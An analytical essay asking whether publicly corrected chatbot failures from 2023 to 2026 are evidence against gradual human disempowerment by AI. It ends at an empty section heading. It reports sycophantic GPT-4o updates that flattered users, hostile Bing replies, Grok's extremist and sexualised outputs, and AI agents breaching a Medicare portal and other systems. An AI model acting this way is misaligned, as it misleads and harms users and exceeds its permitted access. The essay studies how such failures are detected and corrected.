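# Do Corrected Chatbot Failures Tell Us Anything About Gradual Disempowerment?

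## The argument from corrected failures and the scenario it is meant to answer

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over human work and judgment in many small steps, even if no AI system ever rebels or seizes power. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, and five co-authors set out the hypothesis under that name in January 2025.

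Since 2023 the public has watched several AI chatbots go wrong. Microsoft's Bing Chat became hostile to some users, and OpenAI's ChatGPT flattered users so much that it encouraged delusions. The developers changed their products, often within days. Some people take this record as a reason to worry less about AI in general, including gradual disempowerment, because they think society notices mistakes and corrects them. Others reply that a chatbot misbehaving in public is about the easiest AI problem to notice, so success with it may be little evidence of how well society would handle harder ones.

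The dispute depends on the difference between incidents and slow drift. An *incident* is a dated, nameable event in which the public sees that an AI system has failed or caused harm. An incident is a *corrected incident* if the developer then changes or withdraws the system. *Slow drift* is a change in AI systems, or in how people use them, that builds up in small steps, none of which looks like a failure.

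### The optimistic argument

Written out in steps, the optimistic argument runs as follows.

1. AI progress is gradual, so each new system is only somewhat more capable than the last.
2. Dangerous kinds of failure therefore show up first in weaker systems, where they do limited damage.
3. Developers notice these early failures and repair what caused them.
4. The repairs, and the lessons behind them, carry over to stronger systems.
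5. So errors do not accumulate into a catastrophe.

OpenAI has defended its own release policy in much the same terms. *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post the company published in about March 2025, contrasts two views of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person, will arrive. OpenAI once expected a sudden jump. On that view, developers can prepare only by treating today's systems with more caution than their power seems to call for, which is why the company at first withheld its early language model GPT-2. OpenAI now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and it thinks developers make the next system safe by studying how the current one behaves in real use. It calls this policy iterative deployment and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The policy is also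 meant to give people time to adapt, because they meet slightly stronger systems one after another. OpenAI's earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* used the same reasoning when it proposed releasing less powerful versions first, to reduce the number of situations in which developers have only "one shot to get it right".

According to Fortune's *OpenAI ex policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI* (2025), Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's head of policy research, argued that the 2025 post tilts the company towards releasing models unless someone has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His objection to this burden of proof is particularly relevant to slow drift, which by definition presents no immediate danger at any single step.

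Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a more detailed version of the argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* in August 2019. He predicted that AI systems would fail in less serious ways before they failed in ways that caused human extinction, and that researchers would learn from the earlier failures. He expected others to disagree with him about whether developers would fix the underlying problem or apply a superficial fix and redeploy. As evidence that they would fix the underlying problem, he cited the response to unfair AI systems. After someone noticed that the systems were not particularly fair, researchers did a great deal of work on the problem while the systems stayed in use. Shah supported keeping them in use because he thought their benefits outweighed the unfairness.

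In that conversation, Shah put the chance that advanced AI would *not* cause human extinction by working against people at about 90%, a figure he called extremely rough. It covers only AI systems that pursue goals at odds with ours. He separately described a scenario in which people slowly cede power to AI systems that do things better than they can, until those systems run the entire economy and people have little say in it. Shah accepted that people could lose control of the future this way without any AI deceiving them. The 90% estimate does not cover this scenario, though an optimist might want to quote it against gradual disempowerment.

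Shah now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In an interview with Wiblin, recorded in December 2025 and published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in June 2026, he still expected developers to see many of the problems in advance and deal with them, but he qualified several steps in the argument. He thinks capabilities grow smoothly, whereas a model's tendency to behave badly can change a good deal between versions because it depends on details of the last stages of training. When DeepMind reacts to a safety problem in a released model, it mostly adjusts filters around the model and leaves the weights (the numbers that training produces) alone. He also does not count the good behaviour of today's systems as much evidence about future ones. His original worry was that people would be unable to follow the reasoning of the systems they oversee, and current systems are not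 yet capable enough to pose that problem.

OpenAI's post makes a general argument and cites none of the chatbot incidents. The incidents become relevant when someone offers them as confirmation of steps 2 and 3, because failures did surface while the systems were still fairly weak, and developers did act. Whether the developers fixed the failures is a separate factual question. Adler, a former testing lead at OpenAI, asked this in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, after OpenAI had changed ChatGPT to curb its sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests). He pointed out that the company had not run the right tests and so had not known that the model was disobeying its goals, and he wondered what such tests would have shown.

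### Gradual disempowerment

OpenAI sorts AI failures into human misuse, misaligned AI and "societal disruption", which covers rising inequality and shifts in dominant values and norms. The company expects some societal disruption to be unavoidable and wants societies to decide the trade-offs democratically. It does not promise that developers will fix what goes wrong. Gradual disempowerment belongs mostly in this category, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues doubt in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that societies would keep the ability to decide. Their argument has six claims.

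1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, currently produce outcomes that broadly satisfy human preferences. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them that way: deliberate human action, such as voting, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both of these weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
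4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems influence one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse. A rich industry, for example, can buy influence over its own regulation.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

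The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Kulveit and his co-authors use "alignment" to mean how well any system, whether an institution or software, satisfies what people want. *Explicit* alignment comes from things people do on purpose. In the economy they strike, boycott firms and choose employers whose work they approve of; in politics they vote; in culture they teach, criticise and moderate. *Implicit* alignment needs no such intention. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms therefore supply what people want because people have wages to spend, and people have wages because firms need their work.

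States similarly depend on people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff offices, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. For Kulveit and colleagues, the best existing comparison is with "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue. Such governments need less from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the military, and their citizens take less part in politics. On culture, Kulveit and colleagues argue that ideas have always needed human hosts, so beliefs that ruined the people who held them tended to disappear with those people. AI systems that produce, spread and consume culture would weaken that limit.

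Nobody has to intend the result, because a firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to a competitor that does not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Attempts to correct one system can also push the problem into another. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid every citizen an income, it would protect people's spending power but leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

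"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of severity. Under *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. GDP grows, crime falls and public services improve, yet AI systems make more and more of the decisions. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some respects are more expressive than ever but have little influence over the states around them. Under *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment could hide the approach of absolute disempowerment. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete, so anyone who watched only wages would see no sign of trouble until late in the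 process.

Kulveit and his co-authors argue that societal systems can drift while each AI system successfully follows the "local specification" of its goals, that is, does the job it has. This part of their hypothesis bears most directly on corrected failures. A bank's software might approve sound loans, a ministry's might draft clear regulations and a newspaper's might pick stories that its readers enjoy. Each owner would be satisfied and have no fault to report. If people lost influence over lending, law and public debate, they would lose it through the combined effect of these arrangements, which no developer could undo by withdrawing a product. Kulveit and his co-authors add that the process may undermine the usual means of correcting course and cause kinds of harm that people find hard to recognise beforehand.

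*Gradual Disempowerment* makes a theoretical case from mechanisms and historical parallels. It does not claim to have measured any disempowerment so far, and it presents the outcome as plausible without giving a probability. It also holds that people can still intervene. A peer-reviewed version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), made the same case in July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues.

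### The legibility-gap reply

The *legibility gap* is the difference between how readily people see a sudden public failure and trace it to a cause, and how readily they do the same with slow drift. A reply to the optimistic argument starts from that gap:

1. The corrected failures were easy to see, easy to trace to one developer and embarrassing to that developer. (Empirical)
2. Those features explain much of why the developers corrected them. (Empirical, and causal)
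3. Slow drift lacks those features, because it comes in small steps, involves many firms and users at once, and often makes money. (Partly a matter of definition, partly empirical)
4. If gradual disempowerment happened, it would happen mainly through slow drift. (Part of the hypothesis, with an empirical side)
5. Success with one kind of problem is evidence about another kind only so far as the two share whatever produced the success. (A principle of inference)

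*Conclusion:* the record of corrected failures may not bear on gradual disempowerment.

Part of the first premise is true by definition, since an event that nobody noticed could not have entered the record. A list of corrected incidents leaves out every failure that stayed hidden and every one that a developer left uncorrected, so its length cannot show what fraction of AI problems get fixed. It is still a factual question whether each failure could be traced to one company and whether that company cared.

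The second premise is harder to establish because it concerns causes. A developer might have acted out of embarrassment, or because its own staff had spotted the problem and would have fixed it anyway. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a parallel claim about governments. It argues that they are often reactive by design, and that a demonstrated failure makes worries about AI understandable to a much wider coalition than a forecast can. If that is right, conspicuous events matter for correction by governments as well as by developers.

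On the third and fourth premises, slow drift comes in small steps by definition, but whether it is profitable or hard to trace depends on the case. A company may choose or train a chatbot so that people return to it more often (engagement optimization). Users may come to find it difficult to decide or cope without one (dependence). An organisation may hand over decisions piece by piece without ever choosing to give up control (quiet delegation). These changes could differ a good deal in how visible they are, and any of them might eventually lead to a death or a lawsuit, which would make it an incident. The hypothesis would then be about slow drift that does get noticed, perhaps late.

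The phrase "may not bear" in the conclusion has two possible readings. On the strong reading, the record of corrected failures is no evidence at all about gradual scenarios, so someone who has studied every chatbot incident since 2023 should think gradual disempowerment exactly as likely as they did before. This reading requires an extreme form of the second premise, in which the failures were corrected only because they were visible, traceable and embarrassing. It fails if the corrections were partly due to anything that would also work on slow drift, such as staff who monitor how people use a product or a practice of comparing new versions with old ones.

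On the weak reading, the record is some evidence, but less than a count of corrected incidents suggests. This reading requires only that the three features explain a substantial part of why the failures were corrected. It would fail if developers and governments corrected slow changes about as reliably as sudden ones. Neither reading is itself a reason to expect gradual disempowerment, since a person could accept the strong one and still think the hypothesis far-fetched on economic or political grounds.

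Shah's fairness example suggests what evidence against the strong reading might look like. Unfairness in an AI system is usually a statistical pattern across many decisions, so it resembles slow drift more than a chatbot's outburst, and many researchers began working on it while the systems stayed on the market. The example doesn't show whether their research made the deployed systems fairer, or whether it would have started without a scandal.

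## What the corrected failures of 2023 to 2026 had in common

Part of the reply to the optimistic argument is that developers corrected their chatbots largely because the failures were visible, traceable and embarrassing. Most of the well-known cases come from four products, which allow a rough test of this claim: Microsoft's Bing chat, the image generator in Google's Gemini chatbot, the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results, and Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Another case is OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering ChatGPT update in 2025. In these cases, correcting the failure took up to five steps.

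1. Someone notices the bad output.
2. That person can show it to others, usually in a screenshot that needs little explanation.
3. Everyone can tell which company made the system.
4. The company loses something while the failure continues, such as its reputation or the patience of regulators.
5. The company can make a cheap change. It can edit the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), switch off a feature or go back to an earlier version.

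| Case | Faulty version goes live | First public report | Acknowledgement | Change | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chat: hostile or amorous replies | 7 February 2023 | 23 November 2022, about a test version; screenshots of the released version by 14 February 2023 | By 16 February | 17 February: cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day | Microsoft began loosening the cap on 21 February; in February 2024 users drew similar replies with special prompts |
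| Gemini: historically false images of people | Early February 2024 | By 21 February | 22 February | 22 February: Google switched off images of people | The fault could not return while the feature was off |
| AI Overviews: absurd or wrong answers | Mid-May 2024 | Late May | 30 May, in detail | By 30 May: more than a dozen technical changes | Google kept the feature and expected some further errors |
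| Grok: unprompted talk of "white genocide" | 14 May 2025 | 14 May | 16 May | xAI restored the earlier prompt | Another set of faulty instructions went live in July |
| Grok: antisemitic posts and praise of Hitler | 7 July 2025 | 8 July | 9 July by Musk; apology on 11 July | 8 July: xAI paused replies, then removed the instructions | A failure in Grok's image tool followed in December |
| Grok: sexualised images of real people | During 2025, with a surge in late December | By 2 January 2026 | None from xAI by 2 January | 9 January: paying users only; 14 January: block for everyone on X | Reporters still obtained such images |

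### Someone notices

Microsoft could have caught the Bing fault before release. It opened a limited preview of the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and planned to extend it to millions of people within weeks (Microsoft, 2023). The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, an old code name, and became hostile to some users. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes a very similar complaint from 23 November 2022, when a user in India posted a transcript on Microsoft's support forum. In it, the user warns the chatbot that its behaviour will be reported, and the chatbot replies that nobody will listen.

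Nobody at Microsoft seems to have acted on the post. Matsakis (2023) reports in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* that another user wrote that the company should remove the bot or fix it completely, and the support agent who answered asked whether the matter was about Bing at all. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, later claimed that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with no complaints of this type, but then conceded that his team had apparently missed some cases.

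In February the same sort of reply reached a large audience. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, told The Ringer (2023) that he tested the chatbot after seeing other people's screenshots. On the evening of 14 February he had a two-hour conversation with it in which it told him it loved him. Willison reported in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (2023) that his collection of its strangest replies had drawn over a million visitors.

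Microsoft responded with a post about the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, which acknowledged that chats of 15 or more questions could lead to a tone the company had not intended. It added that most users would never run into this, and that 71% of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up. That figure alone would have given a company little sign of a problem. The post was out by the morning of 16 February, when Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft* (2023) covered it. Roose's column, *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, appeared the same day, and Microsoft capped the length of chats a day later. The column may have hurried Microsoft along, but the company already knew of the problem from users who were posting their chats.

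The Bing case is the closest this record has to a controlled comparison, because the developer and the fault were roughly the same in November and February while the audience was very different. It supports the reply's causal claim, with some reservations. Microsoft said that the trials in India had begun with earlier models and had informed its work on the new Bing, and Fortune could not confirm that the transcript was genuine. A company might also reasonably treat a fault as less urgent in a small trial than in its main product, but Parakhin's remarks suggest that the complaint never reached anyone who could judge its urgency. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be impossible to discover in the lab. That is a fair defence of learning from real use, but real use had apparently revealed the problem three months earlier.

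Sudden failures can also go unnoticed when no member of the public reads the output. This happened in 2026 with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the entry. On 30 July Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed breaches dating back to April. The earliest breach therefore went undisclosed for at least three months, though Anthropic may have known about it for only part of that time.

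Each of these intrusions was a single act on a particular date, as abrupt as anything Bing's chatbot wrote, so speed does not fully explain the legibility gap. The chatbot failures came to light quickly because the output went straight to people who could recognise it as wrong and had somewhere to post it.

### The output fits in a screenshot

The errors in Gemini's images were easy to see. Users who asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era got racially diverse groups, and requests for America's Founding Fathers also produced people who were not white. MobileSyrup (2024) reproduced a user's post of such images from 21 February 2024. Google acknowledged the problem and paused images of people the next day, as Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported. The feature had been live for about three weeks, so most of the delay came before the images spread widely.

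Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave Google's explanation of the fault. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for a picture of football players may want players of more than one ethnicity. The tuning failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Separately, the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

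The problem that the tuning was meant to prevent is much harder to show than a mistake like a picture of a Black Nazi soldier. If an image generator draws nearly every footballer with the same ethnicity, no single picture is wrong, and someone would have to count hundreds of pictures to show the pattern. Google tried to address this problem without waiting for a scandal over Gemini, which counts against the strong reading of the reply, that only visible failures get corrected. Earlier publicity may have played some part, though, since Raghavan mentioned past problems with image generators.

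AI Overviews show how poorly screenshots measure the size of a problem. Google announced the feature for all US users in May 2024 and expected it to reach hundreds of millions of them within about a week, according to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*. People soon shared answers recommending eating rocks or using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. In its reply, *AI Overviews*, Google traced the rock answer to a satirical article republished by a geological software company, and the glue answers to jokes on discussion forums. It also said that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. Some of the most alarming examples, about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars, were fake.

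The public therefore drew Google's attention to errors that were funny, rare and in some cases invented. A slightly wrong answer to a common medical question could do more harm, but people would have little reason to share it. Google reported finding content policy violations on fewer than one in seven million unique queries that showed an AI Overview. This figure covers harmful or obscene material, so it doesn't measure how often the answers were wrong. Google said only that, in its own tests, AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older kind of highlighted search result.

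One Grok episode mostly lacked the screenshot condition. In early 2025 Grok named Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation, and xAI then changed the system prompt to shield them. When this came out in February, xAI removed the lines and blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. But The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) found that the answers stayed softer after the removal, and that Grok had become more cautious about subjects such as climate change. In tests that April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt had not changed.

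The added lines were easy to quote, and xAI removed them. The softer answers could be noticed only by asking Grok the same questions at different times and comparing the results. The Decoder suspected that xAI was steering the model by other means, and an xAI engineer replied "Good point" to a call for more openness about such methods. An ordinary model update could also have shifted the answers. This case is the most like slow drift of any in the record, and it is the one that nobody corrected. It can't show on its own whether slow drift tends to go uncorrected, since xAI may have been content with the softer answers.

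### A named developer with something to lose

Every case in the table has one obvious developer, so the table cannot show how much it matters to have one. There is a little evidence that people will hold a developer responsible even when others contributed to the failure. Google took the blame for the worst AI Overviews, although satirists and forum users had written the text behind them. Governments also took up the sexualised images with X and xAI, even though X users had requested them.

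In *Google's AI search setback*, the technology newsletter Platformer argued that AI Overviews also give people ever fewer reasons to leave Google for other websites, and described the web as in "managed decline". People could see this change coming and knew which company was behind it, but Google stood to gain from it rather than lose. Platformer expected Google to slow down or reverse only where that suited the company, which was preparing to put advertisements in the overviews. Google fixed the answers about rocks and glue within about a week, but it did not announce any plan to send more visitors to other sites. It disputed that there was a problem, saying that links in the overviews led to higher-quality clicks.

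Platformer made a prediction a few weeks after launch and did not measure lost visits. Google's reply does not rule them out, because each remaining click could be worth more while the total number of clicks falls. The comparison does show that attribution without loss was not enough to get this change reversed, even though both effects came from the same product and company.

The first three conditions held for the sexualised images, but correction was still slow. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported on 2 January that xAI had said nothing for days about an image of two young girls that Grok had posted on 28 December. Chan's *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (2026) reported that the company faced a backlash from governments around the world by 6 January. At the peak, users were making Grok undress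 people thousands of times an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

xAI's first restriction left the tool available to paying users. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked access to Grok on 10 and 11 January, and *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes other countries demanding internal data or threatening to suspend X. On 14 January the company announced a block on such edits for all X users, paying ones included, as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported. That was 17 days after the image of 28 December. Google had needed a day or two once its images spread.

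There are several possible reasons for the difference. Some users wanted the tool, and a company that sells access to a feature can lose revenue by removing it. Filtering edits of real photographs may also be harder than refusing to generate any images of people. Or xAI's management may have minded the criticism less than Google's did. Bad publicity alone did not bring a quick fix, and the wider block came only after governments had begun to act. This is mildly encouraging for the optimist, because governments could in principle also act on a change that embarrasses nobody, although in this case they were reacting to images that anyone could see.

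### A cheap change is available

In the second *The new Bing & Edge* post, Microsoft presented its cap on chat length as a minor restriction, since most users found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The chatbot also began declining to discuss its feelings or Sydney. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reported that Microsoft raised the cap to six turns the following Tuesday because users had asked for longer chats, and Microsoft said it intended to raise it further. The cap prevented the long chats in which the model had misbehaved, but it didn't change how the model would behave in them.

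Google switched off Gemini's images of people, which were a recent addition to a separate app, but kept AI Overviews, which were part of its main product. SiliconANGLE's *Google details AI Overviews changes designed to tackle inaccurate content* (2024) dates Google's account of the repairs to Thursday 30 May. The company had limited satirical material and advice from forums, improved its detection of nonsensical questions, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query where they had been little help. These were real improvements, meant to cover questions that nobody had asked yet, and they cost much less than withdrawing the feature would have.

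xAI made the cheapest repairs of all and had to keep making them. On 14 May 2025 Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. A New York Times reporter documented it the same day. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported that the false statements continued for several hours. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and restored the old one. It also promised to publish its prompts, to stop staff from altering them without review, and to have a team watching for bad answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

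Less than two months later, on the night of 7 July, an update gave Grok old instructions that xAI had meant to retire. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives xAI's account of what followed. Staff noticed undesired replies the next morning, and the update stayed live for 16 hours. By removing instructions and testing the results, they found three passages that together had led Grok to echo and extend extremist posts. These told it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its reply engaging.

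The new monitoring may have shortened the July episode but did not prevent it, and the review process evidently failed to stop harmful instructions from going live. Each time, xAI removed the text that had caused the trouble, but it seems to have kept making hasty changes to a chatbot with a huge audience. This bears on the fourth step of the optimistic argument, that repairs and lessons carry over to later systems. Microsoft's history is no better. In 2016 the company launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot, and withdrew it within a day because it had started posting racist messages. Scott described that failure as a catalyst for solving such problems, but Bing chat, which Microsoft released seven years later, also misbehaved.

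The block on sexualised images was incomplete in a way that closely fits the legibility-gap reply. X had announced curbs on Grok's public output, where strangers could see the images, but much the same service continued in private. For *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot after the announcement. According to dev.ua's summary, they uploaded photographs of themselves in ordinary clothes, and Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests in a first round from 14 to 16 January, including 17 made after a reporter had said the picture would be used to humiliate the person. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* says that a reporter for The Verge got similar results with pictures of himself, free of charge, on the Grok app and website. The first Reuters round began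 on the day of the announcement, so some requests may have come before the block took full effect, but Reuters was still reporting such images on 3 February.

Rohin Shah's remark that Google DeepMind mostly adjusts the filters around a released model, and leaves its weights alone, seems to describe these cases fairly well. Most of the fixes limited what a system would show or when it would run. Such limits can work well for stopping a particular output. They help much less if the problem is the product's purpose, because there may be no offending passage to delete and no feature the company would be willing to lose.

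### Failures that never reached the list

All six rows of the table describe failures that somebody noticed and journalists thought worth covering. Larger collections have the same weakness. For example, the OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry titled *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), which relies on the Reuters tests. If Reuters had not assigned nine reporters to the question, the entry would not exist in this form, but the images still would. A rising count in such a monitor may mean that there are more failures or that more reporters are looking for them.

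The Bing complaint of November 2022 became known through a similar accident. Ben Schmidt, an executive at an information-mapping firm, drew attention to it only after the chatbot had become famous, when people had a reason to look for earlier signs. If the released version had behaved well, the complaint would probably have remained an obscure forum post. We can't tell from the known cases how many similar posts exist about products that never became notorious.

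This selection can also leave out evidence that would support the optimist. Google said it had tested AI Overviews extensively before launch, including with people deliberately trying to provoke bad answers. Any faults it found and fixed then are missing from the list, and they would be examples of correction without public embarrassment. So the list leaves out some failures that developers fixed quietly and some that nobody found, and nobody outside the companies knows which group is larger.

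A fairer sample would start with failures discovered by means other than publicity, such as an audit or a company's own logs, and then track how the developer responded to each. The agent intrusions of 2026 are a small step in that direction, since no user publicized them. They show that developers sometimes find and disclose such failures themselves, and that doing so can take months.

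## Engagement optimization and the GPT-4o rollback

Outsiders rarely learn what a company knew about a chatbot failure before the public complained. OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025 is an exception, because the company published an account of its mistakes and reporters later interviewed dozens of its staff. The case also involves engagement optimization, which can happen without anyone deciding to make a product flattering or hard to leave. A company only has to favour the versions that users seem to like.

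### How user approval enters training

The update changed GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the company's training process. OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large amount of text and trains it to imitate good responses written by people or other models. The model then writes responses to prompts, and OpenAI rates them with several *reward signals*, which are scores that training uses to make some responses more likely than others. One may reflect whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it.

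The weight of each signal can decide which kind of answer wins. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the company's main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *u* is the share of the total weight that goes to user ratings, the totals are:

- frank answer: 0.8(1 − *u*) + 0.5*u* = 0.8 − 0.3*u*
- flattering answer: 0.6(1 − *u*) + 0.9*u* = 0.6 + 0.3*u*

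The frank answer scores higher when *u* is below one third, and the flattering one does above that. These numbers are invented and real training combines more signals, but a modest change in how those signals are weighted could similarly shift a real model from frank answers to flattering ones.

OpenAI thinks something like this happened in April. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and more recent training data. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

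A thumbs-up records how someone feels about an answer at the time. A journalist at Fortune (2025) enjoyed having ChatGPT call some ideas for an outline "a game-changer", and only later wondered whether the chatbot would ever call an idea second-rate. In its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

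User approval had shaped GPT-4o well before that spring. The Wall Street Journal reported, in a passage ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, that ChatGPT asked users to choose between two responses millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the results. Early versions that relied heavily on this method barely improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. But people liked the model, so engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

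According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company released a version of GPT-4o in August 2024 that users tended to prefer, and admitted that it could not yet describe exactly how the responses differed. A company that can't describe what users prefer about a model could pick a more flattering one without knowing it.

### How return rates enter launch decisions

Before a full launch, OpenAI tries promising candidates in an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. According to the postmortem, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between paired responses, and "usage patterns".

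Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told them that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company to track how often people used the chatbot. This was controversial at the time because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of an update's success.

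A company can reasonably track how often users return to its chatbot. People return to a good dictionary because it's useful, and a chatbot that nobody used twice would probably be a bad one. But people may also return because a chatbot praises them, and the company can't tell from the return rate alone which reason applies.

Choosing updates through a series of A/B tests can also miss gradual change, because each test compares a candidate only with the version before it. Suppose reviewers notice a change in flattery only if it reaches 10 points on some scale, and each update adds 4. After five updates the model would be 20 points more flattering than at the start, yet no single comparison would have shown more than 4. Seeing the whole rise would require comparing later versions with a *frozen baseline*, an old version or measurement that stays fixed, as well as with their immediate predecessors.

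OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. Nobody has shown that they all changed the model in the same direction, and OpenAI sometimes reversed itself. It made GPT-4o use more emojis in January 2025 and slightly fewer in March. OpenAI also sells developers access to dated versions of its models, so it could presumably have compared new versions with older ones. But it needed a test of sycophancy to make that comparison, and its launch process did not include one.

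### The April update

For the April update, OpenAI's engineers created many versions of GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company narrowed these to a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety, then A/B tested them with some users. Users preferred the responses from a version known inside the company as HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to return to it daily.

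OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, in what it calls a "vibe check", to catch problems that don't show up in the numbers. Accounts of this stage differ. According to OpenAI, some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. They also report, citing three employees, that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

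Perhaps the team discussed the problem informally and never entered it as a formal objection. The difference still matters for the legibility-gap reply. If the newspaper's sources are right, people at OpenAI had named the problem before any user complained, and the company released the update because its metrics looked good. In that case, better detection would not have been enough, because someone with the authority to stop the launch also had to give the warning more weight than the usage figures.

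As Fortune pointed out, OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to flatter users or agree with them all the time. But no test in the launch process checked whether a model followed that instruction. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, and the results of the tests it did run generally looked good. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the judgment of people who had tried the model.

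OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. In the release notes, it called the changes in tone subtle and said they made GPT-4o "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user jokingly proposed a café selling soggy cereal, ChatGPT said the idea had potential.

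By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it started restoring the model's previous version, which took about a day. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the rollback was complete for free users and would reach paying users soon.

OpenAI made this correction quickly, siding with the users who complained even though users in its A/B test had liked HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe those who complained as OpenAI's most vocal users, and nobody has shown that most people disliked the new version. As with Bing, where most users approved of the AI answers, a product could be popular on average and still have a fault that some people found obvious.

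OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good, and to announce subtle updates as well as large ones. It seems to have kept at least part of the last promise, since its release notes for 2026 describe several small changes in tone. The optimistic argument depends on lasting lessons like these.

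### What the rollback left in place

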